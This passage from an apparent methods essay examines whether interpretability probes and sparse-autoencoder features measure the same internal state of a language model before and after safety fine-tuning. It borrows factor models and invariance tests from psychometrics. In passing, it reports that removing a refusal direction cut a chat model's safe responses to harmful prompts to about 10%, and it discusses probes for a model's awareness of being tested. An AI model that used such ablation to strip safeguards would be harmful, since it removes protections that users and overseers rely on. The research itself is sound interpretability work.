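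Tsatsos's figures for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B suggest that something milder may happen in real models. The base model's probe had an AUROC of 0.899 (d′ about 1.80) on its own network and, kept frozen, 0.926 (d′ about 2.05) on the successor, where a refit probe reached 0.951 (d′ about 2.34). Compared with the base model, d′ was 30% higher with the refit probe and 13% higher with the frozen one. If the whole increase came from larger differences in represented harm, the frozen probe picked up less than half of it. The refit result is not enough to confirm that explanation, because less noise in the successor's activations would also raise d′.

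## When a detector comes to respond to something else

In a configural failure, the probe's score still varies from prompt to prompt but depends at least partly on a property other than represented harm, unlike in a level shift or a turned direction, where it still depends on represented harm. This can happen when the probe always responded to something that merely accompanied represented harm, such as alarming words, and the treatment separates the two. It can also happen when the treatment gives an existing feature a new use or splits one state into two.

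### A probe that always read a correlate

Write S for how strongly a network represents a prompt's wording as alarming. The measurement model then needs another term:

P = τ + λM + ηS + ε

where η (eta) is how much the score changes per unit of S. Suppose that λ = 1 and η = 3, and that S and M are always equal in the untreated network because it takes every alarming prompt to be harmful. Apart from noise, each score is then −2 + 4M, so this looks exactly like the refusal probe with its loading of 4.

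Suppose the treatment teaches the network to answer questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On these benign prompts, M falls from 1 to 0 while S stays at 1. With *b* = 0.4, refusals fall by 40 percentage points, entirely through represented harm. But the score falls only from 2 to 1, so the researcher estimates *a* as −0.25. Even with the correct *b*, the estimated mediated effect is −0.10 and the estimated direct effect is −0.30, so three quarters of a purely mediated effect is wrongly attributed to the direct path.

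A treatment can also make the network respond more strongly to alarming words without changing represented harm. If S rises by 0.5, the score rises by 1.5 points and the researcher reports a mediated effect of 0.15 when the true effect is zero.

In both examples, τ, λ and η are the same in the two networks, and only the relation between M and S has changed. A single-factor model fits the untreated network perfectly but fails to fit the treated one, so anyone who thinks the probe measures one thing would count this as a configural failure.

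### Evidence that harm probes partly read the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but detected only 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from other datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the training datasets' held-out prompts, so high accuracy on those prompts doesn't show that a classifier trained on activations detects harm.

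They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while preserving the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes were therefore responding to something other than harm. This may have been partly the odd English of substitutions like "a bread", since rephrasing removes that as well as the original structure.

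When asked directly, the chat models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly. This suggests that they had the information and the probes failed to detect it, although this test used ordinary benign and malicious prompts rather than the altered ones. Probes on base models failed on unseen malicious prompts about as badly as probes on chat models, so a proxy can track the wrong mediator even before treatment.

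Tsatsos found probes that detect more than a prompt's wording. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes. Part of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, which contrasts toxic prompts with benign ones that sound harmful. There the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, with a margin of only 0.03 for Llama.

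The probes, applied unchanged to the distilled models, flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. On the base models, they flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The higher flag rate after distillation could reflect an increase in represented harm, a level shift, or a stronger response to alarming words. A level shift would also raise scores on ordinary instructions, so those scores can help to identify it. Separating M from S requires prompts on which they differ, such as harmful requests in bland language.

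Probes for concepts other than harm have the same problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The usual scoring set contrasts multiple-choice test questions with real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. The word-counting classifier did equally well on a standard set for refusal. Noël also built directions with the published method after randomly swapping the labels within each pair of prompts, which removes any information about testing. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. If fine-tuning changed how a network handles multiple-choice questions, a mediation analysis using such a probe could register that as a change in test awareness.

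### Old features in new roles

Early work on sparse autoencoders gave some reason to think that features keep their meaning under fine-tuning. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) replaced a chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived. On Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of that ability, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. But on the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

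An old dictionary can reconstruct the new activations well even if its entries are no longer active on the same prompts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this on six pairs of base and chat models, using autoencoders with 65,536 features, of which 100 were active on each token. Moving from base to chat models and from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by only 7% to 8%. They then ran identical text through both networks and selected the tokens whose activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between the two networks, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, the number of features active in both networks divided by the number active in either was 0.1 to 0.5, so the networks shared roughly 18 to 67 of their 100 active features.

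Some of this turnover occurs because the selected tokens were those on which the networks differed most, and some may come from small changes in activations that switch features on or off.

Galichin and colleagues' case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more informative. For the base model and the chat model separately, they listed the 64 base-autoencoder features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and removed that approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's list.

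However, they used different prompt formats for the two networks, and read the chat model at the last formatting token before its answer and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Some of the difference between the lists may therefore come from the format. Also, given what Zhao and colleagues found at the last formatting token, a feature that becomes active there on harmful prompts may represent the coming refusal rather than harm.

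When a feature takes on a new role, the estimated mediated effect depends on which network is used to measure the feature's influence on the output. Suppose a feature is inactive on harmful prompts in the untreated network and has no influence on refusal there. After fine-tuning, its activation averages 2 on those prompts, and each unit of activation adds 0.15 to the probability of refusal. The mediated effect is 2 × 0 = 0 with the untreated network's slope and 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 with the treated network's slope, so it is either none or all of the total effect. A regression with one slope for both networks gives an estimate between these values, depending on how much the feature varies in each network.

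*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) passes every checkpoint's activations through one fixed dictionary and subtracts each feature's average activation before training from its average afterwards. It calls a feature amplified if the difference is positive. This difference estimates *a*, and "amplified" is the right word only if the feature means the same thing at both checkpoints. The study interprets features by the tokens on which they are most active. Doing this separately for the first and last checkpoints would reveal any feature that had become most active on different tokens.

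### Features that only look new

A dictionary trained on the base model can describe the chat model only in terms of base features, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones. Crosscoders are meant to avoid this by learning one dictionary from both networks. For each prompt, an encoder takes both networks' activations and computes a single value f for each entry. Each entry also has one direction per network, and these reconstruct the two activations:

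h_base ≈ Σ f d_base + c_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f d_chat + c_chat

The sums run over the entries, and the c's are constant vectors. An entry whose direction in the base model has length zero contributes nothing there, and researchers have taken such entries to be concepts that chat training introduced.

Since f is the same for both networks, using it as the proxy would give *a* = 0 for every treatment. A researcher would need a separate reading for each network, such as f multiplied by the length of that network's direction. But those lengths can be misleading, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain. The original training method adds a penalty to keep few entries active:

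penalty = f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

If an entry contributes little to the base model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking its base direction to zero, with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the true readings are 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so *a* = 0.6. After shrinkage they are 0 and 1, so *a* appears to be 1. With *b* = 0.4, the estimated mediated effect is 0.40 instead of 0.24. A shared concept can also look new when the crosscoder uses one entry for it in the chat model and a different combination of entries in the base model.

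To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take an entry's direction in the chat model and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖βf d_chat − h_base‖²

where the sum is over the inputs. They compute β_chat in the same way and take the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They then apply the same calculation separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses, to see which error occurred.

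In Gemma-2-2B, 3,176 entries looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active entries, instead of penalising lengths, largely avoided both errors. Minder and colleagues checked its entries by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens, while adding the other half closed 6%.

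Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even the better crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. The evidence therefore doesn't show how often fine-tuning creates features rather than reusing them. A researcher who finds a chat-only refusal feature cannot assume that its value in the untreated network was zero.

### One state that becomes two

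Chat training may also split a state, for example by creating a separate state for refusal at the formatting tokens after the request. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from at least 98% to 81–85% in two other models. Base models have had little or no training on such tokens, so they may have no counterpart to what the chat model computes there.

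Suppose recognising harm and preparing to refuse are one state in the untreated network, and fine-tuning separates them. On harmful prompts, recognition of harm stays at 1 while readiness to refuse rises to 1.5. If the frozen probe has a loading of 2 on each, its average score rises from 2 to 3 and the researcher estimates *a* as 0.25. The correct value is 0 if the mediator is recognition of harm and 0.5 if it is readiness to refuse. The estimate is therefore 0.25 too high or 0.25 too low, and the researcher has to decide what the mediator is to know which.

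The training method can also affect what happens to a state. Nguyen and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning chains, and a preference method called ORPO. In all three of their models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts moved away from the base model's direction and differed between methods. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from fine-tuning on reasoning chains.

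They also ran the models on harmful prompts, replaced the activations of one component at a time with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how much this reduced the tendency to refuse. An effect of 1 means the component accounts for the full difference, and a negative effect means it suppresses refusal. In Llama, the feed-forward block at layer 31 had an effect of 0.90 after training on reasoning chains, whereas after ordinary fine-tuning the strongest effect came from an attention head that suppressed refusal (−0.33). In Qwen, feed-forward blocks in the top layers promoted refusal after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but the block at layer 31 suppressed it (−0.36) after training on reasoning chains.

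If the same component promotes refusal in one network and suppresses it in another, *b* has opposite signs in the two. A regression that fits one slope to both networks could then put *b* near zero and miss the component's influence. But the figures for single components are uncertain. In some networks, the ranking of components changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts. When they reran the same checkpoint of one network, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

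### What makes it the same mediator

In these cases, a statistical test alone cannot determine which state in the treated network, if any, is the mediator from the untreated one. A researcher could look for a state that has the same direction, is raised by the same inputs, or has the same effect on behaviour. A state that meets one of these criteria usually meets the others, but it may not.

Suppose that the untreated network has one state that rises on harmful prompts and makes the network refuse them. When asked whether such a request is harmful, the network also uses this state to answer yes. After refusal training, there are three candidates:

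| State | Direction | Prompts that raise it | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same as before | Requests for medical or legal advice | The answer includes a disclaimer |
| B | New | The same harmful prompts as before | The network is more likely to call a request harmful |
| C | New | Any request the network is about to decline | The network refuses more often |

A frozen probe measures A, a probe refitted on prompts labelled by harm finds B, and a search for the vector that best controls refusal finds C. Suppose A, B and C average 0.2, 1 and 1.5 on the harmful prompts, where the old mediator averaged 1. The three estimates of *a* are then −0.8, 0 and 0.5. With *b* = 0.4, the estimated mediated effects are −0.32, 0 and 0.20, out of the same total effect of 0.30.

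A, B and C also use different units. A's unit is a length along the old direction. B's unit is the gap between typical harmless and typical harmful prompts, so typical harmful prompts average 1 in both networks by definition. C's unit is the amount that adds 0.4 to the probability of refusal, so *b* is equal in both networks by definition.

The best reason to require the same direction in both networks is that the treated network starts as a copy of the untreated one. Light fine-tuning barely changes the later layers' weights, so the same vector should affect them in nearly the same way. Requiring the same direction also prevents the researcher from searching the treated network for a state that fits the hypothesis. But Tsatsos's results show that heavier training rotates directions, and directions aren't unique even within one network. Noël built directions for test awareness from different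 wordings of the same contrast, and their average cosine similarity was only 0.37. Directions built from the same wording but different test questions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995.

A direction shared by two networks can also affect them differently. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that makes its distilled successor backtrack (go back over its own reasoning) but doesn't have this effect when added to the base model. Both models have this state by the direction criterion, but only the distilled model has it by the effect criterion.

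States in the treated and untreated networks can be matched by the inputs they respond to, on the view that a state represents harm because it varies with harm, wherever it lies in the activations. A network that still distinguishes the same harmful requests after its activations rotate has arguably kept its representation of harm. However, many states can respond to the same prompts, including one that only follows alarming words. Requiring a complete match would also be too strict, because it would rule out a treatment that teaches the network to recognise new kinds of harm.

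Matching effects is most directly connected to mediation, since a state that doesn't influence refusal cannot carry an effect on refusal. But it rules out by definition the possibility that the network represents harm as before and refuses at a lower level of it, which is one of the explanations the researcher wants to test.

For the refusal example, matching inputs therefore seems the best starting point, provided that the prompts separate harm from its usual correlates. This approach leaves *b* free to change. The researcher should choose in advance some prompts on which both networks ought to agree, including bland harmful requests and alarming harmless ones, and allow the networks to differ on others. Testing whether the matched state influences refusal is a separate step that requires intervening on that state.

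### When the networks share no mediator

The causal definition of a mediated effect shows why a common mediator is necessary. Write Y(t, m) for the outcome in network t when the mediator is set to m, and M(t) for the level the mediator takes in network t without interference. One standard version of the mediated effect is

E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The first term is how often the treated network refuses, which is 90%. The second is how often it would refuse if represented harm returned to its level in the untreated network. In the original refusal example, M would fall from 1.5 to 1 and the network would refuse 70% of the time, so the mediated effect is 0.20.

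The researcher could make that change to state A, B or C. Raising A from 0.2 to 1 would add disclaimers and leave refusals at 90%. B is already at 1, so nothing would change. Lowering C from 1.5 to 1 would reduce refusals to 70%. The mediated effect is therefore 0 if the researcher calls A or B the mediator, and 0.20 if the researcher chooses C. If there is no good reason to identify any of these states with the old one, M(0) is not a level of anything in the treated network, and the second term has no definite value.

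The regressions still return an estimate, but its *a* is the difference between averages of two different quantities, and its *b* combines the slopes of refusal on each. A small standard error would mean only that the researcher had measured this mixture precisely.

A researcher can still estimate the total effect without measuring a mediator, and can still study what a state does within the treated network alone. For example, Galichin and colleagues' removal experiment shows that the chat model relies heavily on the direction they removed. It doesn't show what share of fine-tuning's effect passed through a change in represented harm, because it compares the chat model with an altered copy of itself rather than with the base model.

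## Testing invariance with several probes as items

A researcher who has decided which state counts as the mediator can use several probes to check whether each still measures it the same way in the treated network. Psychologists do this with the items of a questionnaire. If patients' answers to one item change far more than their answers to the rest, the treatment has probably affected that item other than through the trait being measured. In the refusal example, the items would be frozen probes for represented harm, perhaps fitted on different sets of prompts or at different layers. The researcher would use all of them to score the same prompts in both networks.

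### The factor model

Confirmatory factor analysis gives each probe its own measurement equation. For probe k in network g, where g is 0 for the untreated network and 1 for the treated one,

P_kg = τ_kg + λ_kg M_g + ε_kg

If the errors are unrelated to the mediator and to each other, this implies

E(P_kg) = τ_kg + λ_kg μ_g

Var(P_kg) = λ_kg² φ_g + θ_kg

Cov(P_jg, P_kg) = λ_jg λ_kg φ_g

where μ_g and φ_g are the mean and variance of the mediator and θ_kg is the variance of the error. Nobody observes M, but the covariances carry information about it because M is the only thing that the model allows the probes to have in common. With three probes in one network,

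λ₁²φ = Cov(P₁, P₂) × Cov(P₁, P₃) / Cov(P₂, P₃)

Heckman, Pinto and Savelyev (2013) note in *Understanding the mechanisms* that two measures are not enough, because they provide only one covariance for two unknown loadings. Three probes leave no spare covariance to test whether a single factor explains the scores, so a researcher needs at least four for this test.

The same calculation estimates κ, the share of a probe's variance that comes from the mediator, as λ²φ / (λ²φ + θ). Running a prompt twice cannot provide this estimate.

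The researcher then fits a series of models, each stricter than the last. Four probes supply 4 averages, 4 variances and 6 covariances per network, or 28 numbers in total. The degrees of freedom are the difference between 28 and the number of parameters:

| Model | What the two networks share | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | One factor, on which all four probes load | 24 | 4 |
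| Metric | Also the loadings | 21 | 7 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | 18 | 10 |

Only the scalar model yields an estimate of *a*, which is the difference between the two networks' factor means. To compare neighbouring models, the researcher calculates the likelihood ratio

LR = 2(ln L_free − ln L_constrained)

where L is the likelihood of the observed scores under each fitted model. If the added constraints are true, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are added constraints. Each step here adds three, so LR should exceed 7.8 in only 5% of samples.

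### How much misfit matters

With enough data, this test rejects almost any constraint. Suppose one probe's level shifts by 0.02 units of represented harm relative to the others, and the difference between a prompt's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 500 prompts, the shift is about one standard error, and the test will usually miss it. With 50,000 prompts, it is about nine standard errors. But even using that probe alone would put the estimate of the mediated effect off by only 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008.

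Psychologists therefore also use fit indices that do not grow with the sample. For two groups with N cases in total, the root mean square error of approximation is

RMSEA = √2 × √[(χ² − df) / (df × N)]

where χ² measures how far the model is from reproducing the observed means and covariances, and a negative difference counts as zero. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, treat values below 0.05 as close fit, values below 0.08 as reasonable and values above 0.10 as poor. Their model of an insomnia questionnaire had a χ² of 189.3 with 130 degrees of freedom and 163 patients, which gives 0.075.

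The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than a baseline in which all the scores are unrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_baseline − df_baseline)

A popular criterion for invariance uses the drop in CFI from one model to the next. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) credits it to Cheung and Rensvold. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) accepts metric or scalar invariance if CFI, RMSEA and a third index based on residual correlations each change by no more than 0.01.

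These thresholds come from research on questionnaires, and a change of 0.01 in CFI does not correspond to any fixed error in *a*. For mediation analysis, the difference between the estimates of *a* with and without the constraint is more useful. If freeing one probe's intercept changes *a* from 0.50 to 0.49, the mediated effect changes by 0.004 and the researcher can ignore the failed test. If it changes *a* from 0.50 to 0.30, the effect falls by 0.08, which matters even if the fit indices stay within their thresholds.

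### Differential item functioning

A probe shows differential item functioning if prompts with the same M receive systematically different scores from it in the two networks. *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing* treats this as the other side of invariance: an instrument is invariant when none of its items behaves this way. A simple test estimates M from the other probes and then fits

P_k = β₀ + β₁M̂ + β₂T + β₃M̂T + e

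A nonzero β₂ indicates a level shift, and a nonzero β₃ indicates a change in loading.

However, noise in M̂ can make unchanged probes appear to have shifted. Suppose that fine-tuning raises M by 0.5, that no probe has changed, and that M accounts for 70% of the variance of M̂ within each network. If a prompt in the treated network has the same M̂ as a prompt in the untreated network, its expected M is higher by (1 − 0.7) × 0.5 = 0.15, because the treated network has a higher average M. Each probe, when tested, will therefore appear to have shifted upward by 0.15 units. A researcher who subtracted this apparent shift from every probe would reduce the mediated effect from 0.20 to 0.14. The factor model avoids this error because it estimates the noise separately.

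Testing probes individually can also detect changes that a joint test misses. Verdam and colleagues calculated the power to detect a medium-sized change in one intercept and one loading in three datasets of 89 to 163 patients. A joint test of all the constraints had a power of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.74 to 0.94 for tests of the individual changes. But more tests produce more false positives, so the researcher should adjust the significance threshold.

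Large differences in item functioning are common when language models are the test-takers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how benchmark questions function in English and in other languages. An average of 48% of questions functioned differently on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and 32% did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the probability of a correct answer by roughly 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. If a probe that flags prompts shifted this much, and a flagged prompt were 40 percentage points more likely to elicit a refusal, the error in the mediated effect would be about 0.09.

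### What changes when prompts take the test

The standard comparison of groups assumes two separate samples, but the two networks receive the same prompts, so their scores are far from independent. Müller, Verdam and colleagues (2022) handle this dependence in *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*, where patients answered questions before and after therapy. They put both occasions into one model, with a factor for each, and let each item's errors correlate across occasions.

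For four probes, the model has eight scores per prompt, two correlated factors, and a correlation between each probe's errors in the two networks. The error correlations will probably be high, because a probe's error comes from the prompt's other content, much of which is the same in both networks. If they are 0.9, the standard error of a probe's level shift, at a given M, is about a third of what the separate-samples model gives. Ignoring the pairing would therefore hide moderate shifts. The paired model has 15 degrees of freedom at the configural step instead of 4, but the metric and scalar steps still add three each.

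Errors shared between probes are harder to deal with. Probes trained on the same labels are likely to pick up the same accidental features, such as alarming words, and the factor model will treat whatever they share as part of the mediator. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analyses a similar problem for language models that judge other models' answers. If every pair of judges has positively correlated errors, adding judges cannot increase the independent evidence without limit. For probes whose errors all have the same variance and a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of k probes is as precise as the average of

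k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, four probes are worth 1.6, and no number of probes is worth more than 2.

Shared errors also inflate the estimate of κ. If M accounts for 70% of a probe's variance but the factor model's estimate is 90%, correcting the earlier estimate of 0.14 gives a mediated effect of 0.16 instead of 0.20.

The choice of prompts can also hide the problem. Successful harm probes will correlate strongly on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, because they all learned to separate the two classes. A single factor may then fit well even if the probes use very different cues. Fitting the factor model within each class is a stricter test, though the mediator varies less within a class and the estimates are less precise. Training the probes on datasets with different accidental features would help more than adding probes.

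### Two readings of the same four shifts

No amount of data from one probe can separate a true change from a level shift. Adding probes doesn't solve this, even if the loadings stay the same, because each new probe adds one observed change in score and one unknown level shift. With k probes there are k observed changes and k + 1 unknowns, which are the k level shifts and the true change.

What several probes do provide is a test of whether their changes are consistent with one another. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, prove that if a treatment affects the indicators only through the latent variable, then

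[E(P_k | T = 1) − E(P_k | T = 0)] / λ_k

must be the same for every indicator k. This can fail even when a single factor fits the covariances perfectly, so a good factor model of the untreated network is no guarantee.

Suppose a researcher has four probes with equal loadings in both networks and divides each score by its loading, so that all four are in units of represented harm. After fine-tuning, the averages on the harmful prompts have risen by 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the probes are equally noisy, the scalar model settles on a rise of 0.4 and a mediated effect of 0.16. It misses three of the probes by 0.1 and the fourth by 0.3, so with enough prompts the test rejects it. The researcher then has to decide which probes changed:

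| Reading | *a* | Level shifts | Mediated effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth probe fell | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The other three rose together | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Both readings reproduce the four changes exactly. Each uses two parameters, one for *a* and one for the size of the shift, so they have the same likelihood, degrees of freedom and fit indices. Yet represented harm explains two thirds of the extra refusals in one reading and about an eighth in the other.

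If the probes change independently, one is more likely to have changed than three, so it is reasonable to go with the majority. But if the first three learned from the same labels and the fourth from different ones, a single change in how the network handles alarming words could have moved all three. Both readings then involve only one change, so the majority is no longer a good guide. Software that frees one intercept at a time will usually still select the reading in which only the fourth probe changed, without a warning about this problem.

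VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's condition also applies to the outcome. Within one network, the gap in a probe's score between refused and answered prompts should be proportional to the probe's loading. If the gaps for the four rescaled probes are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, the fourth probably responds to the coming refusal as well as to represented harm. Including it would inflate the estimate of *b*. The condition holds even if something else influences both harm and refusal, so the researcher can check it without adjusting for confounders.

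### Anchors, and drift that all the probes share

To choose between the readings, the researcher needs an anchor, a probe or prompt on which the measurement works the same way in both networks. In principle, one anchor per factor is enough, since Heckman and colleagues' estimate requires equal intercepts in the treatment and control groups for only one designated measure of each factor. In the example, anchoring on the first probe gives *a* = 0.5, and anchoring on the fourth gives *a* = 0.1. Each choice fits the data perfectly, so the data cannot show which anchor is right.

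Anchor prompts, such as bread recipes, are more promising. If represented harm stays at zero on them, any change in a probe's average there is a level shift. The first reading is correct if the fourth probe falls by 0.4 on these prompts and the others do not move. The second is correct if the first three probes rise by 0.4 and the fourth does not move. But this replaces an assumption about a probe with one about the treated network, and safety training might raise represented harm even on bread recipes. The shift may also differ between ordinary prompts and alarming ones, as it did in one of Shire and Kim's OLMo-2 cases.

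Without anchors, the test is blind to any drift that affects all the probes in proportion to their loadings. If training adds the same vector Δh = cd + u to every activation, where d is the harm direction, probe k shifts as it would under steering, by

w_k·Δh = λ_k c + w_k·u

The first term has the same pattern that a true rise of c in the mediator would produce, so only the second term can make the probes disagree. If all four rescaled probes rise by 0.5, the scalar model fits perfectly and gives a mediated effect of 0.20, even if the whole rise is a level shift and the true effect is zero. Adding more probes with the same shift would not reveal the error.

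The metric invariance test also misses a change in loadings that all the probes share. If every loading rises by a quarter in the treated network, the metric model still fits perfectly, but it overestimates the mediator's variance in that network. Harmful prompts whose true average is still 1 then appear to average 1.25, which produces a mediated effect of 0.10 even though the mediator has not changed.

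Shared drift is plausible because all the probes read activations from one network that one treatment has changed, and Shire and Kim found similar shifts when they replaced their linear probes with small neural networks. Passing the test therefore rules out only one kind of error, in which some probes change relative to the others. Failing it is more informative because it shows that at least one probe no longer works as it did.

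### Invariance tests in randomised trials

Invariance tests detect differences that experimenters create deliberately. In *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* (2024), Lasker reports five experiments. In the first, people answered a questionnaire about either the meaning of life or the meaning of "gavagai", a nonsense word. The two sets of answers severely violated invariance when treated as measurements of the same thing.

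The second and third experiments are closer to fine-tuning. Lasker randomly assigned people to watch either irrelevant videos or videos that explained the rules behind figural matrices, a type of puzzle in intelligence tests. Those who learned the rules did better on the matrices than their scores on other intelligence tests would predict, and invariance failed badly. A researcher who used only the matrices would have concluded that a short video raised intelligence. The last two experiments tried to change people's beliefs about whether abilities can grow. Invariance between the groups could be achieved before the treatment but not after, and only the control group's answers stayed invariant over time.

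In the video experiments, the other intelligence tests served as anchors because the treatment did not teach them. The results therefore don't show that the method would detect a treatment that distorted every measure equally.

In ordinary trials the results are more mixed. *Validity of a Common Measure of Intimate Partner Violence Perpetration* (Clark, Bergenfeld and colleagues, 2024) re-examined three trials in Rwanda and South Africa that aimed to reduce men's violence against their partners. The measure was invariant across groups and over time in one trial, but changed over time in the treated group in the other two. In one of these, it became invariant when Clark and colleagues replaced the separate factors for physical and sexual violence with a single factor, and the trial's conclusions then matched the published ones. In the other, it did not reach even partial invariance, in which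 some items may differ but the rest are invariant.

In a comparable network study, the original comparison of factor means would lack a common scale, so the estimated mediated effect would be hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues summarise an earlier study of women's experience of violence that had milder problems. All four trials were invariant across groups. Three needed one loading or threshold to differ over time, but this barely affected the estimates.

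Re-analyses of therapy trials also found changes in measurement with small consequences. In the insomnia data that Verdam and colleagues examined, the intercept of "difficulty staying asleep" fell after therapy in the treated group but not detectably in the control group. Accounting for this reduced the treated group's estimated improvement from 1.92 to 1.75 standard deviations. An error of the same proportion would turn a true mediated effect of 0.20 into about 0.22. In a trial with cancer survivors, one subscale's loading rose in the treated group and fell in the control group, but accounting for this hardly changed the estimated improvement. In a trial with diabetes patients, a loading fell in both groups, although the joint test had not detected any change.

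Müller and colleagues found that loadings changed only in the treated groups in three trials of therapy for fatigue. For example, the item "I tire easily" became more closely tied to fatigue in treated cancer and diabetes patients. These changes did not affect the estimated benefits.

These results are more reassuring about isolated faults in an otherwise sound questionnaire than about drift shared by all its items. If therapy had changed the standard by which patients judged every symptom, in proportion to the loadings, the whole change would have appeared as improvement in the models. The re-analyses also excluded people who did not complete enough of the therapy, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly randomised.

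A larger body of evidence suggests that the consequences are often bigger. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies of response shift, 89 of which gave enough information to compare results before and after adjustment. In 61 of those 89 studies (69%), adjustment changed the statistical significance of at least one result, its size category, or a decision based on it. Adjustment changed 41% of individual results in one of these ways. Decisions changed in only 8% of the studies, but few studies examined decisions. Many of the studies asked patients to rate their earlier health again from memory, so faulty recall may explain some of the changes.

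Heckman and colleagues are unusual in testing invariance between treatment groups as part of a mediation study. They examined the Perry preschool programme, which randomly assigned 123 disadvantaged children to treatment or control, and asked how far gains in cognitive and personality skills explained its effects in adulthood. Their decomposition,

E(Y₁ − Y₀) = (τ₁ − τ₀) + Σ α_j E(θ₁ʲ − θ₀ʲ)

is the direct effect plus a mediated effect for each measured skill. (The τ's here are intercepts of the outcome, θʲ is skill j, and α_j is its effect on the outcome.) They estimated the measurement equations separately for the two groups and did not reject equal loadings or equal intercepts.

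A probe study should follow this procedure, but the result here is weaker evidence than it may seem. With so few children, the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also left out only the intercept of the first measure of each skill, which Heckman and colleagues had to assume was equal in both groups. If the programme had changed how teachers or parents judged children in general, all the measures of a skill could have shifted together, and the decomposition would have attributed the result to that skill.

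### The dispute over how much invariance to require

Survey researchers disagree about whether failed invariance tests are a problem. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the non-invariance between countries results arithmetically from scales with fixed ends. If almost everyone in a country chooses the highest answer, answers have little room to vary together, so the items appear to function differently than in other countries even if people understand them the same way. Welzel and colleagues add that an index with such non-invariance can still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

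In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues make three objections to an earlier online version of Welzel and colleagues' paper. First, they argue that factor models for ordered categories already deal with fixed ends. Second, checking an index against other variables presupposes that its scores are comparable, which is the point in dispute. Third, Welzel and colleagues had not justified treating the items as parts that make up the construct rather than as signs of an underlying trait. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert reply that a mathematical proof and an empirical example support their original argument.

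A researcher who uses probabilities instead of raw probe scores can mistake a change in the average score for a change in loadings. A logistic probe converts a score of 0 into a probability of 0.50, a score of 2 into 0.88 and a score of 4 into 0.98. A two-point rise in the score therefore adds 0.38 to the probability if it starts from 0, but only 0.10 if it starts from 2. If a treatment raises the average score, the loadings on the probability scale will appear to fall even if the probe's relation to the mediator is unchanged. Using raw scores avoids this problem because they have no ceiling.

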